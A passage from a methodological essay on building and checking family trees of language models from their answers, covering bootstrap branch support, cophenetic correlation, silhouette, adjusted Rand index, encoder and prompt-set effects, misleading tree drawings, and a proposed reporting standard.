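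The most direct check of branching is Yax and colleagues' test on five descendants of Mistral 7B. Two are fine-tuned versions of OpenChat 3.5, two are fine-tuned versions of OpenHermes 2.5, and one comes from Zephyr 7B Beta. The tree has only two internal branches, each separating a pair of siblings from the rest. Only one of the 15 possible unrooted trees for five models has both branches, so finding it with the mathematics prompts and again with the code prompts is unlikely to be luck. But siblings are an easy case, and the test provides little evidence about the deeper branches between families. The tree from the code prompts also had its root at the wrong ancestor, so the order in which the lineages separated was not reliable even in this easy case.

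### Cophenetic correlation

To compute the cophenetic correlation, researchers list each pair's original distance and the distance at which the two models' clusters merge, and then correlate the two lists. In average linkage, each merge distance is the mean of the original distances it replaces. The squared correlation is therefore the share of the variance in the distances that the tree accounts for:

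$$r_c^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{merge distances})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{original distances})}$$

The 0.886 in *One Token Is Enough* means that the tree accounts for about 78% of the variance.

In the three-model example, the original distances are 0.17, 0.21 and 0.22, and the merge distances are 0.17, 0.215 and 0.215. The cophenetic correlation is 0.98, although support for the pair is only 70%. With 1,000 items in the same proportions, support would be over 99%, but the correlation would still be 0.98 because it depends on the distances, not the number of items.

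A few distant models can also produce a high cophenetic correlation. Suppose 31 models have random distances from one another, with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and a 32nd model is 0.90 from all of them. Separating the distant model from the rest accounts for about 86% of the variance in the distances, so the cophenetic correlation is at least 0.93. But the 31 models have no real groups, so the other 29 groups that average linkage draws among them would be noise.

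### Silhouette

The silhouette measures how well a model fits a group that researchers have assigned it to. Let a be its mean distance to the other members of its group and b its mean distance to the closest other group. Its silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A value near 1 means the model is much closer to its own group, and a negative value means it is closer to another. Researchers usually report the average over all models.

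The average silhouette can be positive even when developers' models don't form groups. In the earlier example with three developers, each with two large models and one small one, the small models merge with each other first. A large model is on average 0.175 from its siblings and 0.30 from each other developer's models, so its silhouette is 0.42. A small model is on average 0.25 from both its siblings and each other developer's models, so its silhouette is 0. The average over all nine models is 0.28, although no developer's models form a group in the tree.

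Like the cophenetic correlation, the silhouette describes one table of distances. It doesn't depend on the number of items unless the distances themselves change.

### Cut height and the adjusted Rand index

To compare a tree with a list of families, researchers often cut it at some height and treat each piece as a cluster. The adjusted Rand index then compares pairs of models. Let I be the number of pairs that share both a family and a cluster, F the number that share a family, C the number that share a cluster, and T the number of all pairs. The index is

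$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{I - FC/T}{\tfrac{1}{2}(F+C) - FC/T}$$

The term FC/T is the value of I expected by chance. The index depends on the height at which the tree is cut, so it can miss groups in the tree.

The 32 models of Qiao and colleagues can illustrate this. Suppose that GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 72B split off one at a time and that, unlike in the real tree, the remaining members of every family formed a perfect group. The same tree would then give these values:

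| Clusters | What they contain | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The two outliers, and the other 30 models together | 0.006 |
| 6 | The two outliers, one cluster of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and one each for Qwen, Llama and Mistral | 0.50 |
| 8 | The two outliers, and one cluster for each family | 0.93 |

Cutting the tree into six clusters to match the six families puts three families in one cluster, because the outliers take up two of the clusters.

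The index of 0.023 in *One Token Is Enough* comes from cutting the tree into 19 clusters, one for each family label. To explain the low score, the paper points to a catch-all category of 17 unrelated models, several families with only one member, and family resemblance that appears more between nearest neighbors than in compact clusters. The labels can explain only a small part of the result. Pairs among the 17 unrelated models make up about 11% of the pairs that share a label, so a tree that recovered every other family would still score high. The nearest-neighbor explanation fits the data better, but outliers could also have taken up many of the 19 clusters. The cluster sizes would show whether they did.

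For developer groupings, researchers don't need to choose a cut, because branch support counts a group at whatever height it forms.

### A changed encoder

Some distances depend on which encoder researchers use to turn answers into vectors. Qiao and colleagues re-encoded all the models' answers with three other encoders, none from a company whose models they tested. The new distances between models had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 with the original distances, and 19 to 22 models had a nearest neighbor from the same family, compared with 21 under the original encoder. GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 72B remained the two outliers, so the original encoder, which came from the Qwen developers, probably didn't cause Qwen 2.5 72B's unusual position.

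This is good evidence that the main pattern isn't peculiar to one encoder. However, every version used the same answers to the same prompts. If two models were paired only because of the choice of prompts, all four encoders could reproduce the pairing. Qiao and colleagues also collected only one answer per prompt from each model, so, as they point out, their distances include some randomness from text generation.

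Even with the same encoder, distances can vary because of a random step in the calculation. *LLM DNA* joins a model's 600 answer vectors into one very long vector, then uses a random projection to reduce it to 128 numbers. A projection of this kind changes the distance between two models by about 6% (one standard deviation). Some of this error cancels when two similar models are compared with a third, but short branches could still depend on the random numbers. Researchers can check for this by building the tree from several projections, or avoid the problem by computing distances from the full vectors.

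### A second prompt set

Comparing trees from two sets of prompts comes closer to testing what branch support is meant to measure. Yax and colleagues drew one tree from mathematics prompts and another from code prompts. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom formed clear clusters in both. The Pythia models were mixed with Falcon, OPT and GPT-3 in the mathematics tree but formed a distinct branch in the code tree. Claude 3 also resembled Google's models on code but not on mathematics, so the obvious alternative to check when testing a Claude group is a grouping with Google's models.

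Two prompt sets are too few to measure support, since a group can only appear in neither tree, one or both. A group with a 50% chance of appearing in the tree from any one prompt set has a 25% chance of appearing in both trees if the sets are independent, and a group with a 70% chance appears in both about half the time. The two sets also covered different subjects, so a group could appear in only one tree because of the subject or because of the particular prompts drawn. Bootstrapping the prompts within each set would help distinguish these two causes.

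*LLM DNA* compared distances from two sets of 200 prompts drawn from different sources. One set came from a reading test and a commonsense quiz, the other from two sentence-completion tests. The correlation was 0.78, and the paper concludes that the structure doesn't depend on which data it comes from. That conclusion is too strong, because the two sets of distances share only about 61% of their variance, so the two sets could still group many models differently. Building a tree from each set and listing the groups that appear in both would have tested the branches directly.

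The paper also tried prompts made of random words. With these, a classifier identified related pairs of models with 95% accuracy, compared with 92% for ordinary prompts. But the test contained only 83 documented pairs, such as a model and its fine-tuned version, and 83 random pairs, most of which are easy to tell from documented relatives. Accuracy with the paper's three encoders fell from 92–93% to 83–87% on a test restricted to models that share the Qwen2 tokenizer, which are usually more alike. Weak branches are most likely among close relatives like these.

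### Repeated answers and providers

*One Token Is Enough* measured how much randomness in the models' answers contributes to the distances between them. The paper split each model's answers into two halves and compared the halves as if they came from different models. The median distance was 0.140 between halves of the same model and 0.463 between different models. This shows that most models have a recognizable pattern of answers, but not that the pattern would place them in the same branch on different tasks.

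The company that serves a model can matter more than the randomness. For models available from more than one provider, the median distance between two providers' versions was 0.227. In 10 of 34 comparisons, the two versions were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The largest distance was 0.716, between two providers' versions of Llama 3.2 3B. According to the paper, these differences may have innocent causes, such as an updated or compressed version. A small model's position in a tree may therefore depend on where the researchers bought access.

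*LLM DNA* lacks a similar baseline. The paper reports that fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on ten mathematics examples moved it by 0.69, and that 10,000 examples moved it only slightly further, to 0.80. The default settings generate answers with some randomness, so two runs of the unchanged model might also have been some distance apart, and it is unclear how much of the 0.69 came from fine-tuning.

Yax and colleagues also checked their distances by using them to predict benchmark scores. They left out one family at a time, fitted a model to the others and predicted the scores of the missing family. The correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.68, so the distances carry useful information about ability. But the predictions used the similarities directly and not the tree, so they could be just as accurate if several branches were wrong.

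### How a drawing hides weak branches

The simplest way to hide a weak branch is to omit its support value. An average-linkage tree of 165 models contains 163 groups besides the full set, and a reader can't tell from the drawing which of them would recur with other items. Branch length is only a partial guide, because a short branch can be reliable if many items consistently support it.

Printing only the high support values still hides how weak the other branches are. If a figure labels branches with at least 70% support, an unlabeled branch could have 69% or 5%. Readers still see the branch, so they may treat it as part of the result, and they may not realize that the researchers computed a value and left it out.

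Color can suggest groups that don't exist. Yax and colleagues color branches by family and leave model names out of the trees in their main text because most of the names would overlap. An appendix has larger versions with the names. *One Token Is Enough* prints all 165 names and colors them by family. Readers tend to see neighboring names of the same color as a group, but the order of names around a tree is partly arbitrary, since swapping the two sides of any merge leaves the groups unchanged.

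In the tree ((A1, B1), (A2, B2)), neither developer's models form a group. Flipping the first pair gives the order B1, A1, A2, B2. The two A models are now next to each other and have the same color, although they are on opposite sides of the deepest split. To check a colored tree, readers have to find the smallest branch that contains all of a developer's models and see whether it contains anything else.

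The order of models in a distance table can have a similar effect. Qiao and colleagues arrange theirs by family and release date and draw white lines between the families. This layout makes it easy to see that distances within families are often low, but it doesn't show whether an outside model is closer to part of a family than the rest of the family is, which could break up the group. Their average-linkage tree, printed below the table, is more informative because the algorithm formed the clusters without using the family names.

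A tree can also leave out the models that would reveal a weak group. The main tree in *LLM DNA* has families as its leaves, so it can't show whether the members of a family belong together. A tree in the appendix has one model per leaf, but it includes only representative models. The paper describes models from the same family as consistently located together. Readers can check this for the models shown, but a single omitted model could split a family in the full tree.

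### A tree with support values

The *StereoTales* tree of languages pairs Spanish with Portuguese at 40.5% support and groups Dutch with French and Italian at 81.2%. Without the 40.5% figure, many readers would probably have found the Spanish and Portuguese pair more convincing, because the two languages are closely related.

With 1,000 replicates, the gap between the two values is too large to come from chance in the resampling. The pairing of Spanish and Portuguese was missing from most of the resampled trees, so it shouldn't be treated as a finding. The 81.2% support is stronger evidence but falls short of the 95% that Felsenstein proposed.

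The 40.5% doesn't show where Spanish was placed in the other replicates. It might usually have joined one other language, which would suggest a specific rival group, or it might have moved among many. The support for the most common rival group would distinguish these cases.

### Adding support to existing trees

Researchers who still have the models' answers can add support values without querying any models again. Qiao and colleagues could do this with a file of about 40 megabytes from their token-level check, which stores the distance between every pair of models on every prompt. To build each bootstrap replicate, they would only need to resample the prompts, average the stored distances with the right weights and run average linkage. With 10,000 prompts, resampling individual prompts would probably give most groups support near 0% or 100%. Resampling whole benchmarks as well would be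 more informative, since the prompts come from 13 of them and a different mix might change the tree.

Anyone can do the same for *One Token Is Enough*, whose raw answers and code are public. The natural unit to resample is one of the ten tasks, with its four translations kept together. With only ten tasks, the support values would be rough, but they would show which groups depend on one or two tasks.

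For *LLM DNA*, each replicate needs to change how much each prompt contributes to the squared distance. Researchers can do this by multiplying each answer vector by the square root of the number of times its prompt was drawn. Using the same random projection in every replicate, or skipping the projection, lets them measure the effect of the prompts alone.

### A reporting standard

A paper that uses a behavioral tree to make claims about developers should report the following:

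1. **The unit resampled.** State whether the replicates vary topics, items, wordings or answers, which related items stay together, and what stays fixed, such as the encoder, system prompt and provider.
2. **The number of replicates.** A thousand is usually affordable for a distance tree. Give the rule for ties as well, since it can change the support of a close group by several points.
3. **Support on every branch.** If the numbers don't fit in the figure, number the branches and list their support in a table, including the low values.
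4. **Every developer and its closest rival.** Report support for each developer with at least two models, even if its models don't form a group in the drawn tree. Next to it, give the most common conflicting group and that group's support.
5. **Collapsed weak branches.** In the main figure, remove branches below a stated threshold, such as 50%, and let the lines meet at one node. Unlike leaving out a number, this shows readers that the order is unresolved. Put the full tree in an appendix.
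6. **Released trees and answers.** Publish the answer table, the replicate trees and the code. The distance matrix alone is not enough.

A complete entry for the three-model example could read: "We drew 100 items with replacement 1,000 times, using each draw for all models. A1 and A2 formed a pair in 70% of replicates, A1 and B1 in about 14%, and A2 and B1 in about 7%. The remaining 9% were ties, which we did not count toward any pair." With a 50% threshold, the branch above A1 and A2 would stay in the figure, labeled 70%.
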